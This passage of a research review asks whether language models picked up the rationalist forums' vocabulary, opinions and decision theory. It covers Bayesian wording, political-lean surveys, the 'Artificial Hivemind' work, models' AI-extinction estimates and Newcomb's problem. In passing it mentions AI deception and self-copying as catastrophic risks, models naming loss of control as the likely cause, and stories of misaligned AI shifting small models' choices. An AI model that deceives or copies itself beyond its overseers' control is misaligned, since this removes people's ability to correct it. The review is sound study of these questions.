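The models sit exactly midway on this logarithmic scale, but this may not show that they have moved towards the forum, because the forum was the only direction of movement the test could detect. Suppose a fourth body of text, by forecasters and statisticians, had a rate of 80. The models' rate would be within a third of that rate and a factor of five away from each of the others. Forecasting and statistics writing would then be the better fit, and the resemblance to the forum might be a coincidence.

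Even then, a single rate isn't enough to identify the source, because different mixtures can produce the same rate. Text that was one-sixth forum and five-sixths general web would have a rate of 60, and so would text that was about 70% forecasting and statistics. One-sixth is far more than the forum's share of any general corpus, though its share of writing on AI risk might be at least that large.

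The researchers could learn more by counting technical and informal uses of the listed words separately. Statisticians mostly write about a "prior distribution", while forum members write "my prior is that this won't work". *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) counted phrases such as "prior distribution" and "prior knowledge" in twelve Bayesian reference books, and the researchers could count technical uses in a similar way. Suppose that 240 of the forum's 300 uses are informal, compared with 5 of the 80 in forecasting and statistics. The models would match the forum's proportion if 48 of their 60 uses were informal, and would come close to the proportion in forecasting and statistics if only 4 were.

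The test would also need to rule out a general tendency of models to use scholarly words. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, used a method that would work well here. In 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites, 56 words that models overuse rose about 14% above their earlier trend after ChatGPT's release. To see whether that was unusual, Liu made 1,000 lists of ordinary words with similar frequencies, and the largest rise among these lists was about 7%. Researchers could build matched lists for Bayesian vocabulary in the same way and check how much more common the listed words are in model answers than on the web. If many of the lists were also five times as common in model answers as on the web, the result for "prior" and "credence" would not be unusual.

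With a million words from each source, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 60 and 80 about one time in eleven. In practice it would do so more often, because a writer who uses "prior" once tends to use it again. Five million words of model text, or about 12,500 answers of 400 words each, would be enough to tell the two rates apart fairly reliably, and collecting that much is feasible.

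A test of the rationalist style would need prompts that don't ask the model to express doubt. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes a prompt like this, along with others that ask for a number or a hedge, but it limits the answer to one sentence, which leaves little room for a style to appear. The test would need longer answers. It should also count percentages separately from words and exclude statistics that an answer merely reports, such as an unemployment rate.

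### Other people who state probabilities

The result would depend largely on the choice of the fourth corpus, because several professions state degrees of belief explicitly, each in its own way.

Weather forecasters are the most familiar case. The United States weather service has published percentage chances of rain since the 1960s. These forecasts are impersonal, usually use round numbers, and concern events that everyone can check the next day.

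In 1951 an American intelligence estimate described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA, who had helped to write it, meant that the chance of an attack was about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. American intelligence agencies now give such phrases fixed ranges, so that "very likely" means 80% to 95%.

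The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, has a similar scale, but its "very likely" means at least 90%. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave their models the panel's seven standard likelihood phrases, from "virtually certain" to "exceptionally unlikely". GPT-5.4's skill with these phrases may therefore come partly from climate reports and the many articles that explain them.

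Doctors work with likelihood ratios, but they also often give patients frequencies, such as one person in a hundred. In European drug leaflets, "common" means that a side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people.

The sentence "I'd put it at 15%", in which one person gives a single probability for a one-off event, isn't much use in any of these traditions. It is closer to how forum members write, but also to how forecasters write when they compete to predict elections and wars. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) notes that human forecasters typically express uncertainty as explicit probabilities. Many rationalists take part in forecasting, so the two bodies of text overlap. Researchers could separate them by using forecasting and statistics texts from before 2006, when the first rationalist blog began, although some differences would then reflect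 the age of the texts.

Other vocabulary that readers notice in assistants may also have more than one origin. University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* traces expressions such as "load-bearing" and "gated on" in "Claudish", a nickname for the compressed English of Claude Code and other coding agents, to software engineering and other technical fields. Rationalists use some of the same expressions because many of them are programmers, so a list of suspicious words needs to be compared with a technical corpus as well as a statistical one.

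### The case for numbers and the case against

The main advantage of stating a probability as a number is that someone can score it. The usual method is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average, over many forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Developers can also use it as a penalty to train a model to be calibrated.

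Suppose it rains on seven days out of ten. A forecaster who says 70% every day gets a Brier penalty of 0.09 on each wet day and 0.49 on each dry one, for an average of 0.21. Saying 50% every day averages 0.25, and saying 100% every day averages 0.30. A forecaster who says 90% on the wet days and 20% on the dry ones averages 0.019. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but does much worse than the last, because the Brier score also depends on how well the forecasts distinguish wet days from dry ones.

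Kent's colleagues had all accepted the same sentence even though they disagreed completely about the odds, which shows that probability words can hide disagreement when nobody has tied them to numbers.

People usually object to numerical probabilities because they suggest more knowledge than the writer has. An EA Forum post put the chance of doom at 17.42%, which looks like a measurement. The extra digits make almost no difference to a forecaster's score. If the true chance is 17.42%, saying 17% raises the expected penalty by only about 0.00002, and rounding to the nearest ten percent never adds more than 0.0025. Any harm comes from readers who take the decimals as a sign of careful work.

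A deeper objection is that a single probability leaves out how much the writer knows. Someone might give 50% for a coin toss after watching a thousand tosses, or 50% for a war because they have no idea. New evidence should barely change the coin estimate but could easily change the war estimate. Forum writers show this difference by adding a range or an "epistemic status" note. Models seem poorly equipped to do the same, since GPT-5.4 described the spread of a set of estimates badly even though it described their likelihood almost perfectly.

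The argument from scoring is also weakest where the rationalist style has attracted the most attention, in estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A weather forecaster's percentages can be checked against a year of daily results, but extinction estimates have no past cases to be checked against, and nobody would be alive to score them if the event happened.

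## How similar models' opinions are and whose opinions they resemble

A model that learned its style from the rationalist forums would probably have learned some of their opinions too. Opinions are easier than style to match to a group, because pollsters have already asked thousands of people the questions that researchers put to models. Researchers have mostly compared models' opinions with those of countries, political parties and demographic groups, and have separately measured how much models agree with one another. Nobody seems to have compared models' opinions with those of LessWrong members.

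### Comparing a model with a population

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' opinions with American opinion polls, an approach that later studies followed. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, recorded the probability each model gave to each option, and compared it with the share of people in various groups who had chosen that option. The gap between the models and the American groups was about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Widowed people and people over 65 were among those whose opinions the models reflected worst. According to Barmettler's summary in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), the study also found that training on human feedback moved models' opinions towards those of liberal and higher-income people.

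Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the comparison to other countries. They asked one of Anthropic's models 2,556 questions from two international surveys. For each question and country, they calculated a similarity score of 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's answer percentages and the country's. The score is 1 when the percentages are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. They then averaged each country's scores over all the questions.

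One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, the model's similarity to Americans on this question is about 0.55, and its similarity to Russians is about 0.22.

Overall, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of speakers of these languages. Asking the model how a Russian would answer changed its answers, but the new answers often caricatured Russian opinion. For example, it gave a 73.9% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which only about 31% of Russians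 chose.

In a review of recent studies described in USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, Yalda Daryani and colleagues conclude that models tend to reflect "WHELM" perspectives: Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male. On moral questions, models favour individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community. An earlier review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), attributes this kind of skew to training text that overrepresents dominant languages and cultures, and to training models to predict the most probable next word. Both reviews summarise other people's results without adding new measurements, and they share two authors, so their conclusions are not fully independent.

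### The political lean

Researchers have tested the "liberal" part of this description most often. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), eight models played roles in 20 multistage political scenarios. On a scale from −100 (most conservative ideals) to 100 (most liberal), seven models averaged between 19 and 39. The eighth, xAI's Grok, averaged about −8, but its scores varied so much that this did not differ significantly from zero.

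The lean also appears when models write freely instead of choosing from a list. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments eight models covered, put first and developed at length when discussing contested subjects. By all three measures, every model leaned left on economic questions and libertarian on social ones. But the lean was often mild. GPT-4o opened with a left-wing argument in 61% of its answers on economic questions, and Grok 4 in 52%.

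Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that training a model to be harmless and honest always makes it lean left. Avoiding harm and treating people fairly are central to liberal morality, while conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' guidelines rarely mention. A model that states the scientific consensus on climate change or vaccines will also contradict claims more common on the far right. If this is correct, a developer could produce a left-leaning assistant without training it on any text from a left-leaning community.

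Hagendorff's argument works better for some questions than for others. Honesty may settle whether the climate is warming but not how high a minimum wage should be, and people on both sides of the wage question think their opponents' policy does harm. "Inevitability" is also too strong a word, because training can change a model's political lean. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), fine-tuning a model on left-coded examples deepened its left-libertarian lean, and fine-tuning on right-coded examples erased or reversed it. After training on a right-coded set about music, the model agreed most with the rightmost party in the German parliament. Hagendorff could reply that such a model is no longer properly aligned, but this reply comes close to making the claim true by definition.

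These results matter for inheritance because they suggest that post-training caused much of the lean. Hagendorff and Barmettler both cite research in which base models started near the political centre and moved left during post-training. Durmus and colleagues, however, found that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the answers of Anthropic's model resembled. They compared opinions by country rather than by party and tested one company's model from 2023, so their result doesn't rule out a political effect in other models.

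### How far the answers depend on the question

Critics object that a model's score on a questionnaire depends as much on the questionnaire as on the model. Barmettler cites one study in which political test results changed a lot with the wording, but also a later one in which the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing less than 2%. The ranking of models may therefore be more reliable than any one model's exact position.

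Barmettler's own study varied the kind of question rather than its phrasing. Barmettler gave 66 models the 2023 edition of Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates they agree with, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models fell in a narrow region to the left of parliament's average position. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 referendums, asked for a yes or no on each, and excluded one model from the analysis because it mostly refused.

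On the questionnaire, these models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party. On the referendums, they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. The sizes of these gaps are hard to compare because Smartvote offers four answers and a referendum only two, but which party the models agreed with more does not depend on the scale. A model's position on the questionnaire also didn't predict which side it took in the referendums.

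Caution explains some of the votes. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on 40, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. GPT-5.4 matched the national result 97.9% of the time. This might reflect good political judgement, or the model may have learned the results in training, since most of the referendums had taken place years earlier. Some models' answers also varied with the language used. Mistral's model gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on only half of the referendums.

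The way researchers collect a model's answers can greatly affect how closely they match people's. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models and measured the average squared gap between their answers and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. When Mistral's model reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled many answers, it differed from Americans by 0.022, about as much as Western countries typically differ from each other. When it reasoned but always chose the most probable next word, it differed from Americans by 0.188, far more than any two countries in the study differ.

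Libovický also checked whether the models' answers to different questions correlated the way people's do. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for instance, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. In the setup where Mistral's model came closest to Americans' average answers, its correlations differed from Americans' more than any two countries' differed from each other. Its answers were too consistent, as if every respondent held a neat set of principles. A model can therefore match a group's average opinion on each question without resembling any of its members.

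### Counting different claims

Surveys show only which of the listed answers a model prefers. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how varied models' claims are when they answer freely. They tested 27 models on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Falklands War. For each topic, they used the same 200 human-written prompt templates, such as a request for an essay about the topic.

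The researchers used Llama 3.1 to split the models' 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, then grouped claims with the same meaning. A claim joined a group if it and a claim already there implied each other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" would belong together, but "the Berlin Wall fell" would not, because it leaves out the year.

To turn the groups into a score, the researchers used Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a habitat:

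diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. If a model makes four claims equally often, each share is 25% and the score is exactly 4. If another model's shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the sum is about 0.94 and the score is about 2.6. The second model also makes four different claims, but it repeats one so often that its output is only as varied as 2.6 equally common claims would be. A score twice as high means twice as much variety, which isn't true of the sum before the exponential.

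The researchers also had to account for claims missing from their samples. A sample of 1,000 claims might include almost everything a repetitive model would generate on a subject but miss much of what a more varied model would generate, making the two look more similar than they are. The researchers therefore estimated how complete each sample was, mainly from the share of claims that appeared only once. If 200 out of 1,000 claims appear once, the sample is about 80% complete. They then reduced the models' samples to the same level of completeness.

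As a baseline, they applied the method to the top 40 Google results for each topic. The search results scored 3,110 on average and the most varied model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, so the search results were 18.7% more varied. University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than search, but GPT-5's score was 15.7% lower. The real gap is probably wider, because the sample of search results was less complete than the models' samples.

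Variety increased over time in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, with the largest jumps in Google's Gemma 3 and in GPT-5. This counts against the idea that models are steadily converging on a few claims. Giving models web pages also made their answers much more varied. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, which Wright and colleagues attribute to larger models memorising more. Smaller models may also score higher because they make more mistakes, since the score counts a false claim the same as a true one.

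The study provides less evidence about whose claims the models repeat. For topics tied to eight countries, the researchers matched the claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The models reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries and the local-language articles significantly more for none. Some of this gap is unsurprising because the prompts were in English. The comparison is also between whole languages, and a forum's influence would be far too small to see at that level.

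### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known evidence that models resemble one another is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The requests came from real conversations with chatbots. The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Unrelated answers usually score between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical ones score 1.

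When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's models gave the same answer, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

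Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Using the original study's data, they measured the similarity of pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas once with a language model's labels and once by grouping the embeddings.

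| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, from the original study | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, by a model's labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, by grouping embeddings | 61% | 32% |

Many pairs that the original study would count as nearly identical therefore contain different ideas. But a smaller effect remains, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The river metaphor was also more dominant than the original description suggests. It appeared in 90% of the answers Schaeffer and colleagues obtained from the first team, while weaving appeared in about 3%.

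Neither team has human responses to compare with the models'. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that do the same may be reproducing a common human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from paid online workers but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

Jiang and colleagues do not settle why models are alike. They suggest that companies may use similar data or train on text generated by other models. Training on such text would make models alike even if their developers chose different human sources.

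### What post-training leaves out

A similarity score doesn't show which ideas have disappeared. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) looked for the missing ideas by comparing base models with their post-trained versions in eight model families. They asked each model for the best solution to the climate crisis, using 64 wordings of the question 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics.

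Post-training made models mention renewable energy much more often, and nuclear power, social and political change, and alternative economic systems less often. For large post-trained models, the odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times those for small base models. The increase in probability is smaller than the increase in odds. For example, if a base model mentioned renewable energy in 20% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise this to about 92%, less than five times as often.

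The researchers found a similar narrowing when they asked models about poverty and homelessness. Post-trained models were more likely to suggest retraining workers or a universal basic income, and less likely to suggest reforming pensions or the rules for landlords. Recent commercial models mostly continued these patterns, although they mentioned nuclear power much more often than the other post-trained models. Asking a model to brainstorm before answering restored some of the lost variety.

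Some of the narrowing may be good instruction-following. Many of the prompts asked for one "concrete" solution in a sentence, and a post-trained model is more likely than a base model to give one. "Install solar panels" fits that request better than a call for a new economic system. Still, the proposals that became rarer include some of the most radical ones on the left, which doesn't fit well with the view that models are simply left-wing. It fits better with the cautious, centrist votes in the Swiss referendums.

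Peter and colleagues' findings are compatible with the rise in variety that Wright and colleagues measured, because an assistant can give a narrower range of answers than its base model and still give a wider range than assistants from three years earlier.

### From agreement to a source

In Barmettler's study, 19 leading models agreed with one another more than Swiss politicians agree with members of their own party (92.3% versus 88.6%). The scoring may account for part of the difference. It squares the gap between two answers, so a respondent who always answers "rather yes" and one who always answers "rather no" still score 75% agreement, while a firm "yes" and a firm "no" score zero. If models give mild answers more often than politicians do, they will look more alike even when they disagree.

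Even if the agreement between models is real, it is almost useless as evidence that they learned their opinions from one community. Models that had all copied a rationalist forum would agree with one another, and so would models that had all copied the same newspapers. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore close to 1, so the agreement should hardly change the odds between the two explanations. Adding more models doesn't help much, because models that learned from the same text don't provide independent evidence.

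Models may also agree because they are right. Every good model will name Paris as the capital of France, whatever training data its developers chose. Policy questions rarely have such clear answers, but they often depend on facts. If renewable energy is among the best ways to cut emissions, models could each come to favor it by learning from good evidence.

Similar post-training may also explain the shared opinions, since most companies want an assistant that is helpful, polite and unlikely to cause a scandal. Barmettler found no significant difference between the positions of models from different countries, including China and the United States. This makes it less likely that the shared opinions come from the personal views of employees at a few Californian companies. Forum text could still be an influence, because Chinese developers can train on the same English web pages or on text from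 American models.

The demographic findings are more specific than agreement alone, but they describe far too many people to single out rationalists. Rationalists presumably fit much of the "WHELM" description, but so do tens of millions of others in North America and Europe, including many of the journalists, academics and programmers who write so much of the web. Even if all of LessWrong's roughly 22,000 commenters were well-paid, educated, liberal Western men, they would make up about a thousandth of that group or less. A model trained without any text from the forum could match the description just as well.

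To tell whether models resemble the forum or the larger group, researchers would need questions on which the two disagree, such as the chance that AI causes human extinction. They could give the same survey to forum members, other educated liberals and the general public, then see whose answers are closest to the models'. If 80% of forum members and 30% of other educated liberals accepted a statement, and models accepted it 35% of the time, the forum would be a poor explanation for the models' opinions, even if its members closely matched the models on abortion or climate change.

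Libovický's correlations suggest also checking whether models combine opinions in the same way as a particular small community. Few of the community's opinions may be unusual on their own, but its members may combine them in an unusual way, for instance by pairing a view on animal welfare that is common on the left with a view on regulation that is common on the right. If models' answers showed the same combinations across many subjects, a general liberal lean would be a weaker explanation for them than for any single opinion.

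## What models say about AI risk and decision theory

The best way to test whether models learned their opinions from the rationalist forums is to ask questions on which forum members disagree with both experts and the general public. An opinion that forum members share with experts may come from textbooks, and one they share with the public may come from almost anywhere on the web.

Asking models about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choice and prediction that LessWrong members have argued over for years, is more useful than asking them how likely AI is to cause human extinction. AI researchers disagree so widely about extinction that almost any answer would match some of them.

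### An estimate from 241 models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk took the question word for word from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered it. Each model was asked five times at every reasoning setting it had, through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. The 3,330 requests cost about $35.

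| | Models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The mean of 14.4% given earlier for the same survey belongs to a version of the question with a hundred-year limit.

The models agree with one another far more than the researchers do. Some of this agreement arises because Kauk averaged each model's five answers, which cancels out some random variation. Judging by how much the answers varied from run to run, single answers would have had a standard deviation of about 6 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'. The 241 models' opinions are also not independent, because each developer supplied about seven models on average, and many of those are versions of one another.

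Estimates from newer models vary less. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones, although the estimates did not rise or fall with release date. They did rise with price, from 7.0% for a typical model at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Kauk uses price as a rough proxy for capability, so more capable models may give higher estimates, but price also varies with the developer, the amount of training and many other factors.

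Longer reasoning hardly changed the average estimate, but it widened the uncertainty ranges that models gave, mostly by raising the upper end. The stable average is more consistent with models recalling a figure than with working one out from arguments, though individual models' estimates could have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out.

### Where the 10% could come from

Kauk's prompt required a probability with a 90% interval, so the answers are evidence about the models' opinion but not about whether they tend to give numbers unprompted.

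The 10% figure is weak evidence of where the opinion came from. It is a round number between the researchers' median of 5% and their mean of 16.2%. A model trained on news stories about the survey, but no forum posts, might well give the same answer. Kauk thinks the models' answers are probably something like an average of what people have written, adjusted by post-training.

Eighteen percent of the models' explanations contained a word such as "survey", "experts" or "forecasters". This only roughly measures how many relied on published estimates. A model might use a poll without mentioning it within the 150-word limit, and an explanation that says safety researchers are making progress would count even though it cites no estimate.

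Kauk did not ask forum members the same question, and their answers might not have shown clearly whether the models were closer to the forum or to the researchers. If LessWrong's median were 15%, for example, the models' 10% would be equally far from both groups.

Models could instead have learned to state percentages from competitive forecasters, but that looks less likely because forecasters seem to have given lower percentages on this subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Part of the gap comes from the wording, since the tournament's question was narrower than Kauk's: it had a deadline and left out disempowerment.

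Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates than American ones, with odds about 25% higher after adjusting for price, release date and other differences. The estimates therefore probably don't come from rationalist employees of Californian companies, unless the Chinese models learned them from American models' text.

Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether they still give the 10% figure. The experiments described earlier, in which stories of misaligned AI systems changed small models' choices, do not answer this question because they tested how models would act, not the probability they assigned to a catastrophe.

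### Loss of control as the main cause

The models also had to choose the most likely primary cause of such an outcome. Kauk offered four options in random order: "rogue AI", meaning that people lose control of AI systems; competition that pushes companies or armies to use unsafe AI; accidents and failures within organisations; and malicious use. At their default settings, the models chose rogue AI in 88% of answers, competition in 10%, organisational failures in 1%, and malicious use almost never. Rogue AI was the usual answer for 221 of the 241 models.

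This is a stronger sign of a shared narrative than the 10%, because a model could have repeated that number from the survey, but the survey doesn't rank these four causes. The rationalist forums' writing about AI also centres on loss of control, while ordinary news includes plenty about AI-assisted fraud, weapons and corporate carelessness.

However, the question favours loss of control. A terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen might kill millions of people without causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, whereas "disempowerment" is close to a definition of losing control. Kauk took the four categories from an overview of catastrophic risks written by AI safety researchers, so the models were choosing from that field's list and reading its definitions. There is also no human baseline, and the models' 88% would be unremarkable if 85% of AI researchers, or of the general public, would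 also choose rogue AI from this list.

Experts who consider AI risks more broadly do spread their concern across many of them. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks for the following five years. The five they expected to do the most severe harm were dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion.

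Comparing this list with the models' 88% doesn't show that models have a narrower view than experts, because the two studies asked different things. The experts rated each risk separately and could be worried about all of them, but the models could name only one. A loss of $100 billion is also very far from extinction. And "dangerous capabilities", which the experts gave a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, includes deception and self-copying by AI systems as well as deliberate misuse, so it overlaps with rogue AI. An expert could put false information near the top for the next five years and still think loss of control is the most likely way for humanity to end. Testing whether the models' view is narrower would require giving the experts Kauk's question or giving the models the experts' questionnaire.

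### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is a better test because pollsters have asked philosophers, students and LessWrong readers about it, and the groups disagree. A person faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1 million or nothing, and can take just the closed box or both. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that the person would take both.

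The argument for taking both boxes is that the contents of the closed box are already fixed, so taking both yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, whatever it contains. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, recommends taking both.

The argument for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always leave with a million dollars, and people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Evidential decision theory, which treats a person's own choice as evidence about the rest of the world, gives this answer. If the predictor is right with probability p, the expected winnings on this view are:

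one box: p × $1,000,000

two boxes: $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

One box comes out ahead as long as p is above 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss.

The LessWrong post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* gives the forum's 2012 survey results and those from an earlier poll of philosophy undergraduates. The best figures for professional philosophers come from a survey of 1,785 of them, which Bourget and Chalmers describe in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. The table uses the results for philosophers and for decision theory specialists quoted in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. Its last column excludes respondents who were undecided or gave another answer.

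| Group | One box | Two boxes | One-boxers among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong readers, 2012 | 61.4% | 6.6% | 90% |
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 18.4% | 16.1% | 53% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 31% | 39% | 44% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 21% | 73% | 22% |

*A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* reports that the largest polls of non-philosophers are the closest to an even split. The forum therefore differs from the public, and even more from the specialists.

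### How models answer it

In 2025 the blogger jacktlab reported in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* that every major model took one box in Newcomb's problem. Early in 2026 a LessWrong post, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, reported the same for seven newer models from seven companies, three of them Chinese. ("Thirder" refers to the models' answer to a different puzzle.) Both tests were informal, with only a few runs per model, but their results agree.

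If a model answered by drawing at random from a group's opinions, it would be about four times as likely to one-box if the group were LessWrong readers than if it were decision theorists, and 1.8 times as likely than if it were an evenly split public. The seven models' answers are not seven independent pieces of evidence.

Models tend to repeat the most common answer, though, so a bare majority of one-boxers in the training text could produce the same unanimity as a 90% majority. The results count against academic decision theory as the main source, but a model that learned from the general public might give the same answer as one that learned from LessWrong.

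The 2026 post lists other explanations. One-boxing may be easier to argue for in words, human raters may find it more thoughtful or cooperative, or it may be right. A commenter adds that a language model has a special reason to take one box, because anyone with a copy of the model can act as the predictor by running it beforehand.

A variation on the puzzle shows more about how the models reached their answer. When the post's author cut the prize in the closed box from $1 million to $1,001, DeepSeek's and Kimi's models switched to taking both boxes, and the others that answered stuck with one. With the smaller prize, taking one box has higher expected winnings only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. At 99% accuracy, the expected winnings are about $991 for one box and $1,010 for both. DeepSeek's model did this calculation and switched, while Grok got the same result and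 still took one box.

DeepSeek gave the answer that evidential decision theory recommends for a predictor of that accuracy. Grok seems instead to have stuck to a familiar conclusion, as one would expect if it had learned "one-box" as the right answer to Newcomb's problem. The forum is an obvious place to learn that answer, but Grok could have learned it from many other sources, and the evidence is a single exchange with each model.

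### A theory from the forum

The models' vocabulary may be better evidence of their sources than their choices are. In *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing*, the LessWrong discussion of the 2025 test, a commenter pointed out that some models called the predictor "Omega", a name forum members use but most philosophers don't. jacktlab agreed that this suggested LessWrong's influence, but was surprised that none of the answers mentioned the community's own decision theories. Another commenter tried again, and two models mentioned them.

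The best known of these theories is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed. Under this theory, people should choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure everywhere it runs, including inside the predictor's model of them. It recommends taking one box in the standard problem. It differs from simpler versions of evidential decision theory in a puzzle called the smoking lesion, where a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Functional decision theory recommends smoking, because giving up would not remove the gene. In the early-2026 test, every model that answered both puzzles took one box and chose to smoke, which matches functional decision theory on both. Someone with no decision theory might make the same choices, taking one box to get the million and smoking because the puzzle says it is harmless.

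*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a research note on LessWrong, reports that two later models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers. Fable often added that it favoured LessWrong-style theories more generally.

This seems to be the clearest case of models holding an opinion that came from the community. Academic philosophers argue mainly about causal and evidential decision theory, and a model could hardly have learned functional decision theory by name without text by Yudkowsky, Soares or people responding to them. Even if the models endorse it because they weighed the arguments, the community supplied those arguments. The result covers only two models and one question, on a subject few users raise.

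Capability may also play a part. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes a finding by Anthropic that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. Perhaps better reasoners recognise the strength of the case for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. But among people, specialists in decision theory are the most likely to take both boxes, so anyone who credits the models' answer to better reasoning has to explain why the human experts went wrong.

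Post-training can shift these opinions without any text about philosophy. The research note's experiment trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on games against copies of itself. If both copies cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, neither got any. If only one defected, the defector gained 2 points and the other lost 1. The researchers sampled a group of answers to each prompt and scored each answer by how it would do on average against the others. Under this scoring, a defector never does worse than the group's average, so training rewarded defection. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. The researchers chose an artificial setup to get a visible effect cheaply, and they do not know how large the effect would be in commercial training. Other rewards might also push a model away from causal decision theory.

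Kimi's answers also show that a model can agree with the forum's conclusions while criticizing its members. Before the extra training, Kimi mostly preferred LessWrong-style theories when it rejected causal decision theory. Yet it answered "yes" 80 times out of 100 when asked whether LessWrong users are systematically overconfident in their views.

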